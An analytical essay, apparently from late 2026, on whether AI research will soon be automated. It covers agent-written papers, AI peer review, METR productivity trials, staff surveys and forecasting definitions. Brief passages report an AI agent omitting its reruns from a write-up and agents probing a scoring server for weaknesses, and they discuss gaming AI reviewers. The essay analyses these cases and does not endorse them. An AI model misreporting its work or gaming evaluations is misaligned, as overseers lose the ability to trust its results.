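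The engineering went much better. The agents fixed their own computing problems and ran hundreds of experiments without help. Before the study, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators what they expected. Of the eleven who answered a question about error loops, nine thought an agent would get stuck in one, but neither agent did. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak accept was 30%. These experts underestimated the engineering, but most were right to doubt the agents' judgement.

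Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that self-improving AI will soon lead to runaway progress. To guard against these biases, they published the reviews and worked with people who disagreed with them. The page limit was a more objective test. Both papers exceeded it, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

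The agents might have done better with a stronger model or more time. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's best model because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed similarly, except that it spent all its money in just over two days. Extra time probably wouldn't have helped agents that didn't use much of the time they had, but an agent that used the time differently might have succeeded.

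Here Sol recorded its hypotheses in advance and honestly reported a negative result, but in Epoch AI's test it left its reruns out of the write-up. It may have done so because Epoch AI had given it a number to beat. If so, the better-model test gives agents more reason to mislead than the paper test does, though two cases can't establish this.

It is also unclear how much these failures would slow a lab. The study's leaders write in their AI as Normal Technology essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, that agents could speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but they doubt that this would lead to explosive progress. They say they don't know whether labs need such open-ended research to automate the rest. Anthropic thinks labs mostly don't, so the two sides could accept every result in the study and still disagree about when AI research will be automated.

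### How much does an acceptance prove?

Conference decisions are partly luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

An AI developer can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the successes. Suppose that each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance. With 20 submissions, the chance of at least one success is

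$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

*Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) cites an estimate that The AI Scientist can produce a paper for $15. It also shows that many conferences accept nearly the same share of submissions every year. If they kept doing so as people submitted many more cheap AI papers, they would accept more papers in total, and mediocre human papers would be more likely to get in.

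AI reviewers could handle the extra submissions. In less than a day, an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at the AAAI-26 conference. Authors and organisers surveyed for *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference that used AI as both the main authors and the reviewers. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), those reviewers were versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, guided by examples of human reviews from ICLR.

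A reliable AI reviewer would change the argument about automation because it would turn the test of a publishable paper into a score. Agents could revise a paper until its score rose, and labs could train models to earn high scores, as they already do with code. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility because their AI reviewers almost always rejected the agents' two papers. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

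Yamada and colleagues built an automated reviewer. On papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, its decisions were about as accurate overall as those of human reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021, but it made different mistakes.

| | AI reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad papers wrongly accepted | 52% | 17% |
| Good papers wrongly rejected | 17% | 52% |

"Good" and "bad" here refer to the conference's decisions. An agent trying to get papers past the AI reviewer would find it easy, because the reviewer already accepts about half of the bad ones. Newer reviewers are probably better, but agents would look for weaknesses in them too, as Anthropic's agents did with the scoring server.

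### Do AI proofs show that AI can be original?

AI has recently helped to prove some open conjectures. These results are evidence against the general claim that AI can't have deep new ideas, but they don't show that it can direct AI research.

There is a good case that the ability to prove theorems will carry over to AI research. A proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, but it can't assess whether a half-finished approach is promising. Someone trying to prove a hard theorem still has to decide what to try, which partial results matter and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at much the same decisions, but they were older than the systems that produced the latest proofs. If newer models can make these decisions well in mathematics, some of that skill may help them in AI research too.

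But mathematics has a big advantage, because the checker can find one correct proof among thousands of failed attempts. If an AI system makes 5,000 attempts at a proof, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. If it instead makes 5,000 proposals for research directions, of which five are good, a reviewer with the same error rates as The AI Scientist's would pass about four of the good ones along with roughly 2,600 bad ones. Someone would then have to test them all or guess which were good.

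A conjecture also specifies what counts as an answer. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had a question too, but they had to decide which traits to study, how to measure them and how much evidence would be enough. Their reviewers criticised these choices most. The two papers scored at least as well for originality as for quality, which suggests a lack of new ideas wasn't their worst problem.

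Research directions are hard to judge even after years of work. Moonshot and the Stanford team both tested Muon carefully but still disagree about how much compute it saves, and no checker can determine which is right.

A lab may be able to do without good judgement if experiments are cheap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suggest that if only results matter, a research team may need a wide variety of ideas more than taste. They also expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually find methods that people struggle to understand. A lab might use such a method anyway, but a conference reviewer would want to know why it works.

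## What can researchers learn from their own use of coding agents?

Many researchers use a coding agent most days and form their view of automation from that experience. The experience is evidence, but it is easy to misread. In the best-known experiment, developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. People who judge their own gains correctly can still draw different conclusions from the same tool, because the gain depends on how much of their job the tool can do.

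### Developers who thought AI had sped them up

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment they ran at METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, with even odds, whether the developer could use AI for each task.

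Developers who were free to use AI could pick any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, along with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
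| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measurement | 19% more (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

The machine-learning experts included frontier-lab staff and academics from leading universities. Their average forecast was wrong by 57 percentage points. Becker and colleagues pooled the forecasts, so the result doesn't show which group came closer.

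Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though the team found no clear evidence either way.

Experience gave the developers a fair idea of which tasks AI would help with most, though they were wrong about whether it helped overall. AI didn't slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the biggest savings, which were at least a third of their time. The smaller the saving they forecast, the more it slowed them down.

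The slowdown is a poor guide to the tools' effect in late 2026, because they have improved enormously since the study. The setting was also hard for AI, since the projects averaged over a million lines of code, and AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best. Becker and colleagues note that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Much academic research code is small and new, so a doctoral student in 2025 might well have saved time by using AI. The more lasting finding is that people who had used the tools for dozens of hours couldn't tell whether AI was speeding them up or slowing them down.

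### Why METR's newer estimate is unreliable

In METR's second trial, which started in August 2025, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR's February 2026 update, AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%.

Better tools probably explain part of the change from a slowdown to a speedup. METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured, because many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which may have put some of them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

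Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide the whole effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the developer submits only the other seven, the trial will show no time savings.

Some participants also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is more definite that there was a speedup, stating that recent models "cause material acceleration". In its later pilot on a fine-tuning script, METR gave everyone AI and compared a new model with an older one, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI.

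Researchers can also estimate the effect of coding agents from records of their work. METR (2026) took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. These are upper bounds on the productivity gain, partly because they cover only the tasks people gave to Claude.

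Epoch AI used a similar method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 working hours unaided. Without AI, however, OpenAI might never have thought some of this work worth three days of an engineer's time.

### How much faster do Anthropic's researchers think they are?

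In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thought the true figure was "somewhat lower", partly because METR had found that developers overestimate their gains. It still found the overall claim plausible and consistent with its other evidence.

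METR's first trial allows a rough correction. Developers thought AI had reduced their time to 0.80 of what it would have been, when it had actually raised it to 1.19. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of

$$\frac{1.19}{0.80} \approx 1.5$$

If Anthropic's researchers made the same mistake, their real gain would be about 2.7 times. There is no strong reason to expect the same mistake from different people using a much better model, but even if they made it, the gain would still be big.

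It's also unclear what "four times as much output" means. It could mean only that the same tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. A stronger reading is that AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having all its researchers work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and deciding what to test. Critics of the figure think this stronger claim is very unlikely, partly because people who have just received a new model tend to think about the tasks that used to fill their days and haven't yet noticed which other tasks now hold them up.

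The stronger claim is also hard to square with what Anthropic was saying at the time about its overall progress. Kwa, whose estimate is based on Anthropic's code output, cites a formula from Ryan Greenblatt with the same exponents as Tadepalli's model, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With compute unchanged, researchers working four times as fast would speed up progress by

$$4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$$

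But in April 2026, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall progress "well short of" a doubling. Either the researchers had overestimated their gains, or most of them had the weaker meaning in mind.

People can also gain a lot of speed without producing much more of value. METR's survey of 349 technical workers (2026), including 129 academics and PhD students, asked about both. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If the rest of the week is no faster, the average speedup is

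$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9$$

The research may have benefited little. Anthropic's poll should have avoided some of this by asking about projects people would have done anyway, but even those projects can easily include dashboards and extra checks that nobody would have built by hand.

METR is wary even of the answers about value. Seven people reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. METR could look at the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans slightly towards thinking that its staff were more accurate because they knew about the earlier trial, but they may have overcorrected.

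Staff surveys can also underestimate what a model can do. For a risk report in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Their answers were its main evidence that the model couldn't automate AI research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults in the survey. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 0.1%. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for deciding whether to rule out a higher risk level, which may have encouraged low estimates of what the model could do.

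Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research, but based that conclusion mainly on other evidence.

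The two Anthropic surveys were prone to opposite errors, because people asked about their own productivity may recall their most impressive days with the tool, while people asked whether it could replace a colleague may recall its failures. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or people who study productivity rather than individual researchers.

### Why the same tool teaches different lessons

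By Amdahl's law, even a researcher who judges the gains perfectly will speed up less on the whole job than on the part AI helps with. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the job $s$ times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a job that used to take one day now takes $(1-f) + f/s$ days. The overall speedup is therefore

$$G = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

The table applies this to two people who use the same agent, one for 80% of their job and the other for 40%.

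| Speedup on the agent's part | Overall speedup if that part is 80% of the job | Overall speedup if it is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times | 1.7 times |

The first person might be a research engineer at a lab, and the second a professor who spends most of the week reading, teaching students and deciding what to study. If the agent makes its part of their work ten times faster, the engineer gets through 3.6 times as much work and the professor 1.6 times as much. Even if they agree completely about how well the agent writes code, the engineer may feel that it has taken over half the job, while the professor may see it as a good tool.

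They would also notice different amounts of progress. If a new agent did its part instantly instead of ten times as fast, the engineer would speed up by another 40%, but the professor by only about 7%. The professor could reasonably report that not much had changed even while coding agents were improving rapidly.

Neither the engineer nor the professor has learned whether AI can do the rest of their job. After the tenfold gain, the engineer spends about 71% of the working day on tasks the agent doesn't help with. These tasks may be the hardest to automate, so extrapolating from the 3.6-fold overall speedup would be risky. The professor's modest gains would be just as misleading if agents were about to become good at choosing research questions.

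A better sign is whether the agent's share of the job is growing. If it rose from 40% to 60% and the agent still made that work ten times faster, the professor's overall speedup would rise from 1.6 to 2.2 times, which is more than any further speedup of the original 40% could achieve.

A whole lab can run into the same limit. Anthropic says that its employees' work with AI has led to far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

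### Does eight times as much code mean twice as much research?

Researchers can estimate productivity from what people produce instead of relying on their impressions. Kwa did this with the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic and concluded that its researchers were probably getting more than twice as much done.

Amdahl's law would rule this out only if every project needed the same mix of coding and other work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, as Kwa assumes, even instant coding could then only double the speed of the job. Researchers could have finished at most twice as many projects, and so produced at most twice as much code. They actually merged eight times as much, so the mix must have changed.

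Kwa assumes that extra code can partly replace other work. For example, a researcher who can write ten experiments in an afternoon might run them all instead of spending two days deciding which is the most promising. The simplest version of his model is

$$Y = Q_{\text{code}}^{\,0.5}\; Q_{\text{other}}^{\,0.5}$$

where $Y$ is research output and the two $Q$s are the amounts of code and of everything else. Eight times the code with the same amount of everything else gives $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$ times the output.

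The result barely changes if code is a better or worse replacement for other work:

| How easily code replaces other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

If extra code were of little use, people would shift their time to other work, so agents would have to be extremely fast to explain the eightfold rise. If it were very useful, people would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup would explain the rise. These two effects almost cancel out.

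This reasoning assumes that people divide their time sensibly, and METR's first trial is evidence that they don't always. The developers in the trial were free to work without AI, but they chose to use it and lost time. Kwa attributes some of that to inexperience, which is less of a problem at Anthropic, but accepts that people may write more code than they need because it has become fun. He says his colleagues at METR produce plenty of barely useful code, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies between a project's tasks.

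AI may also use more lines for the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as those without it. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is about 4.4 times. The gain in research output would then be between 1.8 and 2.1 times in a version of the model where AI helps less with important code.

Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5 times. By Greenblatt's formula, this would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast, somewhat below METR's later estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October. The calculation covers only coding agents, so any help with reading, planning or analysis would add to the gain. The argument makes a large gain at Anthropic plausible, but it doesn't measure how much useful research the extra code produced.

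### How do academics use agents?

Good data on academic machine-learning researchers are scarce, but Anthropic has run a large trial with social scientists. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that regular use of coding agents among the quantitative researchers surveyed rose from 20% to 40% between March and October 2026. Anthropic recruited researchers who hadn't yet adopted agents, gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. It also followed about 250 researchers who had already adopted agents.

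The researchers with free access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers. A paper usually takes much longer than six months, so more papers may still come. But we would also expect this result if agents speed up the early stages of a project, such as cleaning data, but do little to speed up the later ones.

The groups' use of AI also differed only modestly. For example, 34% of those with free access used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group. The trial therefore measured the effect of offering someone an agent for two months, which could be much smaller than the effect of relying on one every day.

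Researchers who chose to use agents produced more than those who didn't, and an automated grader rated their work more highly. But the randomized trial found a much more modest benefit, and productive people may simply adopt new tools sooner. An academic who sees the same pattern in their own department could therefore give the agents too much credit. Anthropic sells the tool and would presumably have preferred a bigger effect, which makes the lack of extra papers more credible.

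Many academics use AI more for reading and writing than for running experiments. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, across seven fields including computer science and mathematics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When scientists were exploring new directions, they often asked AI to suggest what to investigate. When they were working on a specific question, they usually supplied the question themselves and asked AI to refine or evaluate it.

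The scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. Someone who mostly uses AI to summarise papers and polish drafts, and often has to correct it, has learned little about whether an agent could run a training experiment overnight. However, counting messages may understate the use of agents, because one instruction can start hours of work, while a conversation about one paper can take twenty messages. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field, but this doesn't show how many expected it to take over the research.

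Academics may also be judging older or more restricted models than lab staff use. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it conceded that the model trailed Mythos Preview. Axios reported that only selected technology and cybersecurity companies could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic's researchers had estimated their fourfold gain for Mythos Preview, so most academics who found the figure absurd had never tried that model. Later limits were more targeted. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 less helpful for developing frontier models without telling users. Within 48 hours, it decided to switch them openly to an older model instead. Anthropic had estimated that the original measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, so few academics would have noticed it, but those working on frontier-style training were the most likely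 to be affected.

### Do heavier users expect automation sooner?

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI researchers who use agents more expect their field to be automated sooner. METR's survey of technical workers comes closest. People who used AI more, had used it for longer, or worked with Claude Code or Codex reported larger gains in value. The median respondent expected the gain to grow from 2 times in March 2026 to 2.5 times a year later. But METR didn't ask when AI would be able to do research without people, and someone could expect growing gains and still think that ability is decades away.

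The survey also can't show whether heavy use convinces people that AI is powerful or whether people who already believe that use it more. Both use and belief could also depend on the job, since an engineer who can hand over 80% of the work has more reason to use agents and sees larger gains from them. Any comparison between Anthropic's staff and the public has the same problem, because the two groups differ in much more than how often they use AI.

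A trial like Anthropic's, run with machine-learning researchers, could separate these explanations. Two groups would forecast a date for automated AI research, then forecast it again after one group had used an agent for six months. If that group's median moved from, say, 2045 to 2038 while the control group's stayed the same, the result would suggest that using agents changes people's forecasts. The new forecasts might not be more accurate, since METR's developers also learned from experience and were still wrong about how much AI had helped them.

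## Do the groups still disagree when the question is the same?

The two groups probably do still disagree, but nobody seems to have surveyed both frontier-lab staff and academics on when they expect the same precisely defined event. The closest study so far is a set of 25 interviews, in which lab scientists mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and academics more often saw major obstacles. However, the interviewers deliberately defined "automation" loosely, so the two groups may have had different events in mind.

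### What 25 researchers expected

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 people, all those who agreed out of 182 invited. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at NeurIPS and ICLR, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts.

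| Affiliation | Participants | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 7 | Research scientists |
| Formerly at a frontier lab | 4 | Research scientists |
| University | 9 | 3 professors, 1 postdoctoral fellow, 5 PhD students |
| Other companies | 3 | 2 research scientists, 1 startup founder |
| Nonprofits | 2 | 1 forecaster, 1 research scientist |

The academics interviewed probably take self-improving AI more seriously than most professors do, because they had published on it or colleagues had recommended them for having thought hard about it. The interviews may therefore understate the gap between labs and universities. But the team also sought out contrarians, which could have exaggerated the gap.

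Participants who gave a clear answer saw either a clear path to automated AI research or major obstacles, and nobody fell into the team's third category, for people who saw mostly unknowns. The lab scientists tended to see a clear path. The academics were more divided, and several pointed to obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could remove. Former lab staff had mixed views. Field later wrote that 21 of the 25 participants gave a clear answer, and 12 of those expected current scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers.

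The team gave Claude the anonymised transcripts one at a time and asked it to classify each participant's position. Their published example prompt, for a different question, includes the kind of organisation the participant works for. If the prompt for the question about the path did too, Claude could have read an ambiguous answer as optimistic because it came from someone at a lab. Field alone identified the interview themes, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have found the same ones.

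The samples are also small. Suppose that six of the seven lab scientists and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. Even if affiliation made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would appear by chance about 12% of the time. The interviews are better evidence of how people reason than of how many hold each view. They also provide little evidence about dates, because none of the 14 core questions asked for a year.

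### What did they think automation meant?

Field and colleagues told participants that they were interested in AI systems "able to meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". Eth had proposed a stricter definition in an essay for Forethought, which requires AI to be able to "substitute for any remote R&D workers" at a leading AI company. The team knew of this definition but chose the looser wording to find out what participants had in mind without leading them.

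This was a sensible way to explore opinions, but it means the study can't separate the effect of definitions from other differences. A participant who pictured better coding tools and one who pictured a lab with no researchers were both answering the question as asked.

Unlike the other academics, one professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work. The professor described a "humongous search" through all the settings developers can vary when training or running a model, with AI continually improving its own performance. A doctoral student at Stanford doubted that current language models could have paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.

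The professor and the student might not disagree, because the professor was talking about tuning and the student was talking about something more like inventing the Transformer. The student expected AI to find ways of making pretraining significantly more efficient within one or two years, which is an early date for something that labs would value highly. Whether the student seems skeptical therefore depends on whether an interviewer asks about paradigm shifts or training efficiency.

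Fifteen participants distinguished generating ideas from executing them, and they often expected generating ideas to be harder to automate. Both optimists and skeptics made this distinction, so it doesn't neatly divide the labs from academia. Two participants thought AI would generate ideas easily but have difficulty telling good ones from bad ones. Epoch AI's agents later had this problem when they abandoned or never found the method they were meant to match.

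One scientist at a frontier lab was a different kind of exception, objecting to an "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expecting gradual change, more like a growing supply of labour than a sudden event. On this view, the answer to when AI will automate research depends on how much automation someone decides to count as enough.

### Which definition could both groups use?

Comparing the groups fairly requires a definition precise enough for two observers to agree on whether AI research has been automated. None of the obvious definitions is ideal.

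| Definition | When AI meets it | What observers could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The interviews' definition | AI meaningfully contributes to developing frontier models | How much help is meaningful, although AI at the labs now meets almost any reading |
| Eth's definition | AI can replace any remote research worker at a leading company | Whether cost matters, and whether AI must replace one worker or all of them at once |
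| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI | What a company would really choose, since none is likely to try it |
| A model that trains its successor | A model produces a better model without people | How much better, how large, and whose ideas it may use |
| Threefold acceleration | Two years bring as much progress as six years used to | How to compare very different models, and whether AI was the cause |

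These definitions are hard to compare partly because they apply to different things. *Four views of AI automation* distinguishes a model, a researcher, a lab and the whole economy, each with its own measure of automation. A model can do longer tasks without making any researcher much more productive, and researchers can become more productive without the lab improving its models faster. The post argues that the lab is the most useful unit, because a lab can find its own bottlenecks and use its people and computers to remove them. Nobody had published a study of a whole lab when the post appeared, but METR has since published one on Anthropic.

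Eth's definition applies to workers, and the word "any" makes it ambiguous. Suppose an AI system could replace any single researcher at a lab, because the remaining staff would notice its mistakes, but might fail badly if it replaced everyone. Observers could disagree about whether it met the definition.

The definition of a superhuman AI researcher avoids this by covering the whole research staff together, but its standard is lower than it sounds. If a lab's best possible human team would produce 100 units of research a year without AI, and AI alone produces 110, the lab has superhuman AI researchers. But if people and AI together produce 200, dismissing the staff would cut output to 110. The lab would have good reason to keep them, and Clark's forecast of AI R&D with no human involvement would not have come true.

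A model that trains its successor is easier to picture, and one interview participant suggested a modest version as a milestone, in which an AI system trains a 7-billion-parameter model almost entirely by itself. But building a small model from a known recipe is very different from building a better frontier model. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) allows "minimal human guidance" in its definition of full recursive self-improvement, so people can still disagree about how much guidance counts as minimal.

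Choosing a number would avoid all of this. One lab scientist told the interviewers that the length of tasks AI can complete with 50% success was doubling about every four months, and that 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away. That would take 20 months, until the spring of 2027. Progress has been faster so far. According to Import AI (2026), Clark's newsletter, models had reached about 12 hours by May 2026, and the scientist's schedule would have put that in the autumn.

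Nobody knows what length of task corresponds to automated research. A forecaster in the interviews, discussing thresholds for regulation, said that the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches what people are worried about.

### What would a lab give up to keep its AI?

Labs won't replace their researchers with AI just to test which is better, but they can ask researchers what they would trade for AI. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares two ways of asking researchers how much AI helps them. Anthropic staff used emoji reactions in informal polls to report how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12x in October 2026. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount.

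To compare these answers, suppose that researchers who work $s$ times as fast are worth $s^2$ times as many researchers, because a few fast people have less to coordinate than a crowd. This assumption reproduces Tadepalli's results. A lab would then be indifferent between keeping the AI and keeping a fraction $f$ of its staff when

$$s^2(1 - f) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - f}}$$

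OpenAI's 40% gives a speedup of about 1.3 times. Conversely, even the 7-times speedup Tadepalli used in an earlier calculation would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. He suspects few people at Anthropic would agree.

He also suspects that asking for a multiple encourages people to give big numbers, since someone who would report being 12 times as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%. But the wording can't be the only reason for the difference. The polls covered different labs, and GPT-5.2 was already a useful coding model, so going back to it from the newest AI would reduce productivity less than giving up AI altogether.

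The formula also implies that a lab wouldn't give up all its staff in exchange for any finite speedup $s$, so a measured speedup can't settle when AI becomes a replacement for people. Anyone who extrapolates speedups to a date for the superhuman AI researcher has to choose a threshold, and two careful people could choose very different ones.

### What happens to forecasts when the definition stays fixed?

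The AI Futures Project has forecast the same few milestones several times in 2026. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task.

| Published | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
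| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| November 2026 | AI that beats top experts at virtually every task | 35–65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

Even with fixed definitions, the forecasters had to judge how to measure progress towards them. Kokotajlo's median estimate had been that an automated coder would need to manage three-year tasks with 80% reliability. He cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August, the group was looking for other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that perhaps no finite task length corresponds to the automated coder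 milestone.

The November forecast appears in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR's report on Anthropic influenced it most, leading the group to infer that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Most of its simple extrapolations now point to the second half of 2027, though the one based on staff estimates of their own speedup gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's figures, gives a median of February 2027.

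That is a big revision in three months. The definition hadn't changed, so the revision came from evidence, and it depends heavily on one report about one company. Tadepalli argues that METR overestimated AI's contribution, given the likely growth in Anthropic's compute for experiments. If so, most of these dates are too early.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) looked at the same report, used the same definition and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though "not so far under". He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The remaining disagreement is fairly modest, at least among people who follow the labs closely and share many assumptions.

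Tadepalli objects mainly to the second event. He points out that people who predict late dates usually doubt that AI which excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, because other fields may need data that is slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on whether that would happen. Someone could accept the group's date for automated research and still expect lawyers and doctors to outperform AI for many years.

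### Did a precise question bring forecasters together?

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to write a very precise question for a pilot in August 2025. METR reports that eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029. The experts had experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and only one had a doctorate in computer science, so the pilot didn't compare labs with universities.

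The question measured progress by effective compute, so better methods counted as well as more chips. The event happens if effective compute grows by as large a factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it used to grow by a factor of $g$ a year, the new yearly factor $h$ has to satisfy

$$h^2 \ge g^6, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h \ge g^3$$

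Had effective compute grown tenfold a year, for example, it would now have to grow a thousandfold a year.

Comparing models from different years is the hard part. The question is how much more compute a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier methods, given about three months to adapt them. Prediction error doesn't capture gains from later training, so METR relied on an imaginary panel of experts who would judge the models' relative economic value. The definition gives exact dates and an exact factor, but comparing the models still requires judgement.

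| Condition | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |

Without any condition, the groups' medians were 12 percentage points apart. When both groups imagined AI passing the test of month-long projects, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. The experts may have already expected AI to pass the test, or thought that passing it would make little difference. The two groups could still give different dates for automation, because they may agree about what would follow if AI passed the test but disagree about whether it will.

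The groups agreed less under other conditions. Asked to assume that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. METR also found signs in participants' explanations that some had understood the terms differently, despite the work on the definition.

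The deadline makes the event harder to reach than "three times as fast by 2029" suggests. The two-year period must end by the start of 2029, so it must begin by the start of 2027. If progress continued at the old rate for the first six months, the other eighteen would have to produce 5.5 years' worth of progress, or about 3.7 times the old rate. A lab could therefore automate its research in 2028, as Altman and Clark suggest, and the answer to METR's question could still be no.

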